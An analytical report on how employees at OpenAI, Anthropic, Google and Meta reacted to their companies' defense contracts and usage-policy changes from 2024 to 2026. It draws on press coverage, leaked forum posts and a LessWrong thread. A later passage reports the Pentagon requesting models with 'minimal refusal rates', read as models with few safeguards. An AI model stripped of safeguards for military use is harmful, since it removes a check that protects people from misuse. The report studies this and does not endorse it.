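# Staff Reactions to AI Labs' Turn Toward Defense Work Since 2024

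## Project Maven, the early bans and how the labs entered defense work

Between 2024 and 2026, the leading American AI companies loosened their limits on military use of their models and partnered with defense contractors, and most took contracts from the US Department of Defense. The companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, including its research arm Google DeepMind; and Meta, which makes the Llama models. All four are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general AI models. The Department of Defense is better known as the Pentagon, and the Trump administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025.

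Employees of the labs mostly kept quiet about the change through 2025. In 2026 some signed open letters, some resigned, and some signed an amicus brief, a court filing by people outside a case who want to inform the judges. Much of this followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over red lines, which are uses a company says it won't allow for any customer, such as mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from specified Pentagon work.

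Many lab employees belong to the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. Employees' ability to change a company's course depends on their leverage, meaning their power to harm the employer, for example by leaving, refusing work or speaking publicly. It presumably also depends on the participation rate, which is the number of employees who signed a protest divided by the number who could have signed. The usual comparison for both leverage and participation is Google in 2018, where staff objected to a military contract and the company then let it expire.

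### The 2018 protest at Google

Project Maven is a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI. Google helped the military use machine learning to classify objects and people in the images so that analysts could review the footage faster.

Many Google employees first heard of the Project Maven contract in late February 2018, as word spread inside the company. An internal petition asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel it and to adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology." The petition had over 3,000 signatures in April, according to a New York Times count cited by Fortune (2018). Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported that by mid-May nearly 4,000 people had signed and about a dozen were resigning. These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

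Some objectors thought that humans, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, while others wanted Google out of military work altogether. Those who resigned also complained that executives had become less open with staff and less interested in their objections. Gizmodo found that unrelated grievances, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference, had also contributed. Google responded that the software only flagged images for human review and would save lives. It also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have gone on using without Google's help.

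HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department* compared the about 4,000 people who signed the protest petition with the roughly 85,000 who worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. By that count, a little under 5% of employees signed. The rate within Google was probably somewhat higher, since the 85,000 includes people at Alphabet's other companies who may never have seen the petition. About one employee in 7,000 resigned over the project.

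In mid-May the pressure seemed to have had little effect on Google. Around the start of June, the company said it would not renew the contract, and on June 7 Pichai published a set of AI Principles that included a pledge on weapons. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) attributed the pressure on Google to "employees and others", and the others included more than 200 academics who had signed their own letter. Staff can't take all the credit, but Google had spent three months defending the contract to them, and it's hard to believe that their opposition made no difference.

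Google gave the petitioners less than they had asked for, letting the contract run out instead of canceling it immediately. In its AI principles, Google promised not to build or supply AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to help directly in injuring them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge might not have excluded Maven, since Google could have argued that injury wasn't the principal purpose of a tool for labeling images. Google removed the pledge in February 2025.

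### What the labs barred in 2023

Google's AI Principles were a promise about the company's own conduct, whereas a usage policy sets rules for what customers may do with a company's models. Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that developers make these rules binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's license, and that they can restrict or ban the accounts of users who break them.

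Outsiders have trouble telling how much such a policy achieves. Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023 and found that only three disclosed how they enforced their policies. A company in a restricted industry may also negotiate a private contract with looser terms. Klyman gives weapons manufacturers as a possible example and notes that regulators and the public might still believe the published policy describes how customers use the model. Many of a lab's own employees could believe this too, at least if they don't work on government sales.

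In 2023 OpenAI and Meta both explicitly barred military use. OpenAI's policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples of activity with a high risk of physical harm, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Meta's rules were at least as broad. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* required users to agree not to use the model for military purposes, warfare, espionage or weapon development, or for anything subject to US arms export rules.

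Anthropic had no general ban of this kind. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited the design, marketing, distribution or use of weapons. It also prohibited businesses from covertly tracking or targeting people, and listed "battlefield management applications" as an example. On a plain reading, an army office could have used Claude to summarize its procurement files without breaking any rule. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) had no clause on the military or weapons, though Google did forbid customers to track or monitor people without their consent or to generate content that facilitates violence.

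The common claim that the labs "dropped their military bans" is more accurate for some than for others. OpenAI deleted a ban, and Meta allowed military use of a model family whose earlier license had prohibited it. Anthropic added exceptions to a policy that had never excluded the armed forces as such, and Google withdrew a promise about what it would build. These differences matter when judging the staff, because an employee who joined Anthropic in 2023 had never worked under a rule against military customers.

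### How a model reaches the military

The most direct route is a contract between the lab and the Pentagon, with the lab's own engineers doing some of the work. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to build prototypes for the department by training its models further on the department's data.

A lab can also sell through a cloud provider. In June 2024 Anthropic made two Claude models available in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud service for US government work. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* also announced contractual exceptions to the company's usage policy, which let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning of possible military activities. The policy still barred weapons design and use, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

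Defense contractors give labs a third way into military work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, built Claude into its platform in November 2024, and military and intelligence customers use it there. By mid-2025 this was a normal way for the Pentagon to get AI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) was giving military commands access to models through an Army workspace that runs on another company's product, and was offering models inside existing data platforms. These platforms included the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the program Google had left.

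Militaries can use Llama without buying it from Meta because it is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's involvement. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, the contractor Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations and analyze an adversary's vulnerabilities. Meta can't monitor a downloaded copy or switch it off, so the license is its main means of control. Klyman regards enforcement as a particular problem for open developers, and in 2024 courts had not yet tested comparable license restrictions.

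Much of this work now happens on classified government networks. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level". *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains that Level 6, or IL6, systems can hold information up to "secret", one step below top secret. Palantir runs Claude in its own IL6 environment.

A lab normally enforces its usage policy by looking at what users do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), for example, assigned detection and monitoring to the company's Trust and Safety Team. On a classified network, a supplier's staff can usually see little of how customers use their product. The prompts and answers may themselves be secret, so an employee without a security clearance can't read them, and one who has a clearance can't describe them to colleagues. Members of Congress have also had trouble finding out how the Pentagon uses these tools. Senator Warren's office,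 in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), raised how little the Pentagon tells Congress and the public.

I'd be wrong to call the Google of 2018 transparent, given how late most employees heard about Maven.

The employees who objected to Project Maven in 2018 knew roughly what the software did because their colleagues were building it. An employee who objects to a classified deployment can often judge it only by the contract's wording, if the company publishes it.

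### The turn, lab by lab

The table gives the main steps for each lab. The last column refers to the agreements that the Pentagon announced on May 1, 2026.

| Lab | Policy change | First partnership with defense contractors | 2025 Pentagon award | May 2026 classified-network agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 10, 2024: deletes the ban on "military and warfare" | December 4, 2024: Anduril, for defense against drones | June 16, 2025: up to $200 million | Yes |
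| Anthropic | June 6, 2024: reserves the right to tailor its limits for government customers | November 7, 2024: Palantir, with Amazon | July 14, 2025: up to $200 million | No |
| Google | February 4, 2025: removes the weapons pledge | No clear first: the 2018 principles left other military work open | July 14, 2025: up to $200 million | Yes |
| Meta | Late 2024: opens Llama to US defense work | Late 2024: Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and others | None | No |

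In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI describes the revision of January 10, 2024 only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service, and does not mention the military. That month, the company was already planning cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its later partnership with Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, combined OpenAI's models with systems that protect US and allied personnel from drones (Anduril, 2024). Claude was already running on Palantir's platform when Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership. Google replaced the removed section with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

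The 2025 awards went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. CDAO announced all four on July 14, though OpenAI's had begun a month earlier. The awards' stated purpose was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, for a variety of military missions. The Pentagon wanted OpenAI to build prototypes for both warfighting and office work.

The $200 million figure is a ceiling. In the one award with a detailed public record, OpenAI's, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing (Breaking Defense, 2025). The total was still about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling, at the end of March 2026, according to the contract database HigherGov. By then the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. If money drew OpenAI into defense work, the prospect of later contracts probably mattered more than this one.

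The agreements announced in May 2026 went further, because they put the companies' models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first announcement listed seven companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI) and that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The Pentagon had confirmed its deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI before the joint announcement on May 1, so not every agreement was signed that day.

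The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose of the agreements as "lawful operational use". According to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, the companies agreed to "any lawful use", a term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic had resisted that term. According to DW, its model was at first the only one available on classified networks, and the Pentagon left the company out of the May agreements because of their dispute over safety restrictions.

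The Pentagon also said it wanted to avoid dependence on any single AI vendor. Having eight suppliers on the same networks reduces employees' leverage, because the military loses less when any one supplier refuses a use, whether the refusal starts with management or with staff.

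## OpenAI drops its military ban and partners with Anduril, 2023–2025

In March 2026 WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023, when OpenAI's usage policy still banned military use. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, the department got access through Azure OpenAI, a service that lets Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models.

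The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure Before Military Policy*, another summary of WIRED's story, describes employees noticing Pentagon officials at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and confusion inside the company about whether the ban applied to what Microsoft sold. Microsoft had broad rights to sell OpenAI's technology and had long worked for defense agencies. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told WIRED that Azure OpenAI became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's terms of service. Microsoft didn't confirm that the Pentagon had used the service.

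The story is probably right, though its central claim still rests on anonymous sources. If the Pentagon was covered by Microsoft's terms instead of OpenAI's, it may not have broken any rule that applied to it. The ban would then have included OpenAI's direct customers but not those who came through Microsoft, its largest investor, and an employee couldn't have learned this from the policy page.

OpenAI also would not discuss how it would apply the ban to its own customers. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the military and the spy agencies, told a conference that the agency was looking at ChatGPT as a way to help its analysts. OpenAI's policy seemed to rule this out on two grounds, since it prohibited both military use and "high risk government decision-making." When The Intercept asked how OpenAI would enforce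 the policy in this case (*Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, 2023), chief executive Sam Altman referred its reporters to a spokesperson, who sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. The enforcement clause committed OpenAI to very little, since the company "may" ask a violator to make changes, and repeated or serious violations "may" lead it to suspend or close the account.

### The January 2024 rewrite

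Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's policy explicitly barred "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the new version, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example. It also prohibited injuring others, destroying property and breaking into computer systems.

The new rule barred certain acts by any customer instead of barring military customers altogether. An army payroll office could now use ChatGPT, which the old rule, on a plain reading, had prohibited. The new wording on weapons was slightly broader because it covered using them as well as developing them. This probably made little practical difference, since the old military clause would already have covered most uses of weapons.

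OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. Spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, but wouldn't say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Felix later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security uses, and that the new policy would allow those discussions. Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, was more direct at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 16. Futurism quotes Makanju as saying that the old policy was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought would rule out uses that OpenAI wanted to see. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that OpenAI had also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans, alongside its cybersecurity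 work with DARPA.

Makanju's explanation fits the edit much better. The words "military and warfare" were already easy to read, so a company that only wanted a more readable page could have kept them.

Outside critics focused on what the narrower wording would permit. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support the military's operational systems as long as it wasn't directly involved in developing weapons. She thought this distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had flagged the risk of military use in a 2022 paper written with OpenAI researchers, saw a shift from a clear prohibition toward flexibility and compliance with the law. A lot of weapons development is lawful, so requiring compliance with the law doesn't rule out much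 of it.

Few staff reactions are on record. According to The Hans India, the change surprised some employees, many of whom first learned of it from the press. Executives later discussed it at an all-hands meeting. In *OpenAI Strikes Deal With Military Contractor to Provide AI for Attack Drones*, Al-Sibai cites WIRED's insiders as saying that the turn toward the Pentagon put off some employees but never led to outright protest.

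OpenAI's employees had less to organize against than Google's, who in 2018 could demand the end of a particular contract. In January 2024, OpenAI's staff could object to a changed web page and a couple of projects that few people would refuse to work on, defending software against hackers and preventing suicide. Employees who feared that worse uses would follow had no contract to oppose. The lack of one may explain why staff stayed quiet roughly as well as agreement with the new policy does.

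### From general principles to Anduril

Fortune (2024) reported that by October 2024 OpenAI was pitching its products to the military and the national security agencies, while saying it would still prohibit weapons uses. On October 24 OpenAI (2024) published its reasons for taking on national security work. The company argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that AI could help protect people, deter adversaries and prevent conflicts. It also described a formal process in which its Product Policy and National Security teams checked each proposed use against the usage policy and a set of values.

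OpenAI's examples were mild. It mentioned its work with DARPA, administrative help for the US Agency for International Development and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It suggested future uses in logistics, translation, summarizing documents and research on reducing civilian harm. The list did not include air defense. The partnership with Anduril followed six weeks later, on December 4, so the two companies were presumably already talking when OpenAI published the list.

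The partnership was meant to improve counter-drone systems, which have to detect an object in the air, assess whether it is a threat and respond, often within seconds. Anduril and OpenAI said they would explore using AI models to combine time-sensitive data quickly, reduce the load on human operators and help them better understand what was happening around them. They planned to train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations, and Anduril would also contribute its software platform, Lattice. The companies mentioned GPT-4o and o1 as examples of OpenAI's models but didn't specify which ones they would use.

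In a similar account, which Al-Sibai quotes, a former OpenAI employee told WIRED that the models would help operators assess drone threats faster and more accurately, so they could make better decisions while staying out of danger. By this account, a person still decides whether to shoot. In their announcement, the companies promised "robust oversight" and protocols for trust and accountability, but they didn't publish the protocols or explain who would do the overseeing.

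An OpenAI spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the partnership was consistent with the company's policies and didn't involve developing systems designed to harm others. That claim is defensible if "harm" means harm to people and the targets are drones. It is harder to reconcile with the policy's bans on weapons and on destroying property, because a system that shoots down drones is a weapon in the ordinary sense, and shooting one down destroys property. The company might have answered that its models would only inform the operator and that Anduril's equipment would do the shooting, but Suchman had already objected to that separation in January.

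### The forum debate

OpenAI employees began discussing the partnership on internal forums the day the companies announced it. The Washington Post obtained some of the messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes the Post's story. Some employees who posted supported the partnership. The objections were fairly specific, and leadership answered some of them better than others.

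Several employees doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to defense against drones. They asked how the company would prevent its use against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. Leadership replied that the collaboration was only about defensive systems.

That reply described the partnership's purpose, but the employees had asked what would prevent other uses. Calling the work "defensive" also didn't address their worry about crewed aircraft, since shooting down a piloted plane that is attacking a base is defensive and may kill the pilot. The employees had some basis for this worry, because Anduril and OpenAI's announcement listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats facing US and allied forces before turning to counter-drone work.

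The training data gives leadership's position some support, since a model trained on drone threats would probably be less useful against fighter jets, at least without further training. But combining sensor data and ranking threats are general skills, and Anduril could gather other data. A contract term or a technical control held by OpenAI would have answered the question much better, but The Decoder mentions neither.

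Leadership's assurance also covered only the Anduril partnership. In early 2026 OpenAI joined a team led by Applied Intuition in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. OpenAI's models were to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, and OpenAI considered this consistent with its usage policy. This didn't strictly break the promise about Anduril, but an employee who had taken that promise as a limit on all of OpenAI's military work would have been proved wrong within about 14 months.

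Employees also objected to OpenAI's choice of partner. One accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about damage to its reputation. Anduril was also developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. Altman responded publicly that OpenAI was proud to help protect people who risk their lives for the country. Many of the critics may already have accepted the case for protecting soldiers, but his answer didn't address whether a counter-drone project would help Anduril's wider business, including the attack drones.

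Employees also asked for more transparency. The Decoder reports that leadership responded quickly to the concerns, but doesn't mention an offer to disclose anything specific. Two teams handled the review process that OpenAI had published in October. Most employees had no part in it and, although they could read the company's values, couldn't see how those teams had applied them to Anduril. Some secrecy is understandable in air defense, because an enemy could exploit knowledge of what a system misses, but that is a weaker reason for withholding the partnership's restrictions from the people who build the models.

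Executives also argued more broadly that democratically elected governments need access to the best technology, and that authoritarian states will pursue military AI whatever OpenAI does. Many people in the AI safety community share some version of this view. Some employees replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

This was probably the critics' best point, because they could make it while accepting the executives' premise. If the reason for the work is that democracies should have the technology, it matters which governments get it. Anduril and OpenAI had promised to protect "U.S. and allied" personnel, and Anduril's chief executive spoke of filling gaps in air defense "across the world", but they didn't limit the allies to democracies. OpenAI could have asked for such a limit, or argued that protecting an authoritarian ally's troops from drones was still worthwhile.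 The Decoder reported no reply to this point.

The critics don't seem to have won any concessions in the exchange. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* noted that Google DeepMind employees had signed a letter that year against their company's military work. The OpenAI employees questioned and argued with management, but The Decoder mentions no letter, formal demand or threat to leave.

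### The June 2025 contract

OpenAI's June 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was its first formal contract with the department, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. It went well beyond counter-drone work. The Pentagon's notice, which Dawn's *OpenAI wins $200m contract with US military* (2025) quotes, listed "warfighting" before office work. OpenAI's own announcement, quoted by The Washington Times, instead gave as examples health care for service members and their families, data about military programs and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense".

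Both descriptions can be accurate, but an employee who read only the company's announcement would have had a much milder impression of the job than one who read the Pentagon's.

The contract documents became public in September 2026, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The labs had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They had also promised to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on likely developments and forecast the risks of upcoming models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

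Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants work through a simulated crisis. The Pentagon hoped their participation would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This arrangement was closer to Project Maven than the word "customer" suggests, because the supplier's staff would be helping the military work out how to use the product. Most OpenAI employees would not have taken part, and the public documents don't show how many knew about these terms.

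The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a later, amended version of the contract that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security and having "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and many of the lab's researchers work directly on training models to refuse certain requests. Khlaaf, who had by then also worked at OpenAI as a systems safety engineer, took "minimal refusal rates" to mean a model with few or no safeguards.

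OpenAI says it rejected the wording and never signed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told the reporters hours later to disregard this, and days later said that it wasn't the final text. Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version of the amendment, but this doesn't establish whether the disputed phrase was still in it. The Pentagon said the phrase appeared in no active contract with OpenAI, but it hasn't released the text that would settle the matter, and it blacked out the corresponding passage in the next version. It seems clear that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but we don't know what OpenAI agreed to supply.

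No staff petition, open letter or resignation over the June 2025 contract has become widely known. Employees may have accepted it, felt the argument was over after Anduril, or objected on internal forums without anyone telling a reporter. The award came 17 months after OpenAI dropped the ban and six months after the Anduril debate, so it would have shocked few people who had followed the company. The large public backlash among staff came only with the classified agreement of February 2026.

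### How much the leaked messages can show

The Post reviewed employees' messages, so there is little doubt that some objected to the Anduril partnership, or about their reasons. The Decoder gives neither the number of people who posted nor a breakdown of critics and supporters, so there is no way to calculate a participation rate like the one for the Google petition. The reported exchange could have come from a dozen worried employees or several hundred.

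The sample of messages is probably skewed, and it could be skewed in either direction. Whoever gave the messages to the newspaper presumably wanted outsiders to hear the criticism, and reporters find disputes more interesting than agreement. Employees who approved of the partnership also had less reason to post, since the company was already doing what they wanted. But executives were reading and replying on the forum, so employees with doubts might well have kept quiet, particularly those who had joined recently or whose visas depended on the job.

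WIRED's account of early 2024 has a similar weakness. Its insiders could report fairly reliably that there was no open protest, because they would have noticed one, but they were less able to judge how many colleagues the new policy had put off. An anonymous survey with a good response rate would have been far better evidence than either the leak or the insiders' impressions.

There is even less evidence of how staff reacted in 2025. OpenAI employees debated the Anduril partnership privately in December 2024, and outsiders know about it because someone leaked messages to a newspaper. Without that leak, staff would have looked as quiet after the partnership as they did after the June 2025 contract.

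## Anthropic staff and the Palantir partnership, 2024–2025

No comparable leak from Anthropic is widely known. Its employees may have argued about defense work in 2024 as much as OpenAI's did, but the main public evidence is a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the AI safety community write. Two Anthropic employees explained the company's position there, and other users questioned it.

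### The June 2024 exceptions

Anthropic's usage policy of June 6, 2024 let the company adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers to fit each customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic only had to judge that the contract's restrictions and safeguards were adequate to limit potential harms. The clause didn't require Anthropic to publish an exception or get anyone else's approval, and it didn't specify which rules could change. Anthropic kept the same wording in its 2026 policy.

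Intelligence agencies needed an exception because the general policy prohibited tracking people's location or communications without their consent. Anthropic gave sympathetic examples of the foreign intelligence analysis it would now allow, such as using Claude to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them.

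The policy's other bans, including the one on designing or using weapons, stayed in place. But the line between analysis and weapons use isn't sharp. An analyst could presumably use Claude to work out where a foreign commander was staying and pass the answer to someone who chooses targets, without asking Claude to operate a weapon.

The exceptions also applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's dangers, reserves higher levels for models that could, for example, substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Agencies therefore had no guarantee of the same terms for more dangerous models. Anthropic said this limit applied "at present", so its staff couldn't be sure it would last.

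### Claude on Palantir's platform

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced a partnership covering the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Government staff accessed Claude through Palantir's secret-level environment, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues report in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* that Palantir's customers used the models to find patterns in large volumes of classified data and made decisions using the results.

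Palantir already had long experience selling to the government and a security accreditation that few companies hold. Companies that had mastered the public sector's complex contracting requirements had an advantage in the rush to supply AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Scientific American reported that, with Palantir's help, Claude became the first large language model known to operate inside classified systems.

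Anthropic and Palantir described the uses in general terms, such as reviewing documents and helping officials make better-informed decisions in time-sensitive situations. Their announcement mentioned none of the June restrictions. Its headline referred to "Intelligence and Defense Operations", whereas the June exceptions covered foreign intelligence analysis. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, spoke of giving an advantage to the US government "and its allies". An Anthropic employee who read both texts could reasonably have wondered whether the company had since widened the exceptions.

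Outside critics mostly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Futurism wrote that the deal conflicted with the company's emphasis on safety and asked whether money was the motive, since Anthropic was preparing to raise funds at a rumored $40 billion valuation. It also noted that Palantir had won a $480 million Army contract that year for the Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, remarked sarcastically on X about how much Anthropic cared about existential risks to humanity.

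Futurism also complained that chatbots make things up. This is a problem regardless of anyone's view of the military, because an analyst who trusts an invented pattern can do serious harm while following every rule in the policy.

### Two employees explain the deal

Evan Hubinger gave the fullest public defense of the partnership by an Anthropic employee, in *evhub's Shortform* on LessWrong. Hubinger worked on Alignment Stress-Testing, a team whose responsibilities include looking for safety mistakes Anthropic might be making. Replying to someone who had asked whether Hubinger supported the partnership, Hubinger began by disclosing that he worked at Anthropic and had run the post by the company first, but that the views were his own.

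Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had been "extremely forthright about this internally" and that the deal came as no surprise. Hubinger also thought the deal was good, arguing that people who take catastrophic risks seriously have to engage with the US government and can't realistically stop it from using AI. Using Claude for intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine" to Hubinger, but Hubinger thought Anthropic should consider very carefully before crossing some other lines.

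Hubinger also worried about a version of AI safety that demands protection against every way a government could misuse a model. In a separate exchange, another participant in the thread argued that organizations like Anthropic should put preventing accidents far ahead of preventing misuse, because everyone can agree that human extinction is bad, whereas preventing misuse usually means taking sides in a conflict. Many employees who share this view could work on AI safety for years without seeing a military customer as a betrayal of that work, and Gebru's sarcasm would probably not have persuaded them.

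Anthropic saw the post in advance, so the post is poor evidence of how many colleagues agreed with Hubinger. An employee with a harsher opinion might not have asked for clearance, or might not have received it. The claim about openness is more credible, because any colleague who first heard of the deal from the news could have contradicted it.

A second employee wrote that they had checked internally that the June terms still applied to the Palantir partnership, and that doing so "felt personally important". The employee also quoted an Anthropic support page that listed domestic surveillance, which the June announcement hadn't mentioned by name, among the uses the company continued to prohibit.

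A critic in the thread replied that very few employees had probably seen the contracts, so the answer could be no more reliable than what the person giving it knew. Chief executive Dario Amodei later supported part of the answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, had never been in Anthropic's contracts with the department. The June list of prohibited uses was considerably longer.

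The same critic objected that the support page introduced foreign intelligence analysis with "For example" and then stated that all other restrictions remained. The critic took this to describe one possible exception, leaving Anthropic free to grant others, including for disinformation. This reading seems strained, and most people would take the page as a general assurance. But the usage policy did allow Anthropic to write other exceptions, and publishing a complete list, as the critic wanted, would have settled the matter.

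### Objections in the thread

Tao Lin thought the partnership was probably good but disagreed with Hubinger that keeping AI from the government was unworkable, since bureaucracy and exclusive contracts with older suppliers might delay military AI projects by two years or more. Another commenter expected that the National Security Agency would simply build its own language model. If Lin is right, Anthropic's participation made more difference to what the military could do, which strengthens the case for or against the deal, depending on what one thinks of how the military uses AI.

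The critics' best objection was about enforcement. One pointed out that the law hadn't stopped US agencies from spying on Americans before Edward Snowden's revelations, and that Facebook's rules hadn't stopped those agencies from running disinformation campaigns on its platform. If Anthropic's employees couldn't see how agencies used Claude on classified systems, the critic saw no good reason to expect the contract to restrain those agencies. The proposed remedy was to have a few Anthropic employees check how the agencies used Claude.

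Anthropic's terms for government customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft require them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. But the right to request information is much less useful when the answers are secret, and in the Palantir arrangement another company was an intermediary between Anthropic and the user.

In 2026 Anthropic denied a report in Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that it had raised a military operation with Palantir. Its spokesman said it had not discussed the matter with industry partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters." If so, Anthropic doesn't seem to have used those discussions to find out what its model had done in the operation.

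Training Claude to refuse certain requests was another possible safeguard, since a model can refuse without anyone watching. But this safeguard is imprecise, because the prompt and data given to the model often don't show whether its analysis will lead to a diplomatic warning or an air strike. The terms are also hard to apply. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to work out how to interpret "illegal surveillance of Americans".

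A different commenter argued that nobody should treat usage policies as commitments. They expected Anthropic to allow weapons development if it became profitable enough, and thought this wouldn't break a promise. The policy's text largely supports this view of usage policies, since Anthropic can make exceptions or rewrite the policy at any time. One participant guessed that the existing ban on weapons work was already too strict.

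Anthropic seems to have treated at least some of its limits as more than a matter of convenience, which counts against the most cynical version of this prediction. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that in 2025 law enforcement agencies complained that the company's surveillance rules were holding them back, and that the Trump administration was annoyed. In 2026 Anthropic then refused to give up its two red lines.

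Stephen Fowler found it suspicious that Hubinger's conclusion carried no risk to Hubinger's job, and asked how long Hubinger had studied the effects of US intelligence work before calling this use fine. Fowler also asked what would change Hubinger's mind, and gave the example of a US ally that tortures and kills union supporters using a list built with Claude. Ben Pace, another critic of Anthropic, defended Hubinger for discussing the deal at all but noted that most of the company's engineers stood to make millions of dollars.

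The employees did have a financial interest, and it was somewhat unusual. Anthropic offered early employees a three-to-one match on donations of up to half their equity. Neel Nanda, who had worked there, calculated that this multiplied the equity's value by 2.5, because matching half of it three to one added 1.5 times the original amount. Anyone who joined after about June 2024 got a one-to-one match. An employee who planned to give most of the money to AI safety research would have had a less selfish motive than Fowler suggested, but would still have wanted the shares to rise.

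Money better explains why staff might avoid a public fight with Anthropic than why they might like the Palantir deal. Even at its $200 million ceiling, the Pentagon's 2025 award was only 0.5% of the company's rumored valuation in late 2024.

One commenter also worried about how defense work would affect the model itself. The commenter gave ordinary methods only about a 15% chance of being able to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. If they could, the commenter thought, training would strongly shape how a powerful model behaves, so more could go wrong if the model were trained more for lethal or adversarial work. A frequent critic of Anthropic disagreed, seeing almost no connection between military uses and the main risks from AI. This critic worried more that defense work would impair the company's judgment and make it harder for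 the government and the public to hold it accountable.

The argument about training had little force against the Palantir deal, which apparently supplied the ordinary Claude models. It became more relevant in 2025.

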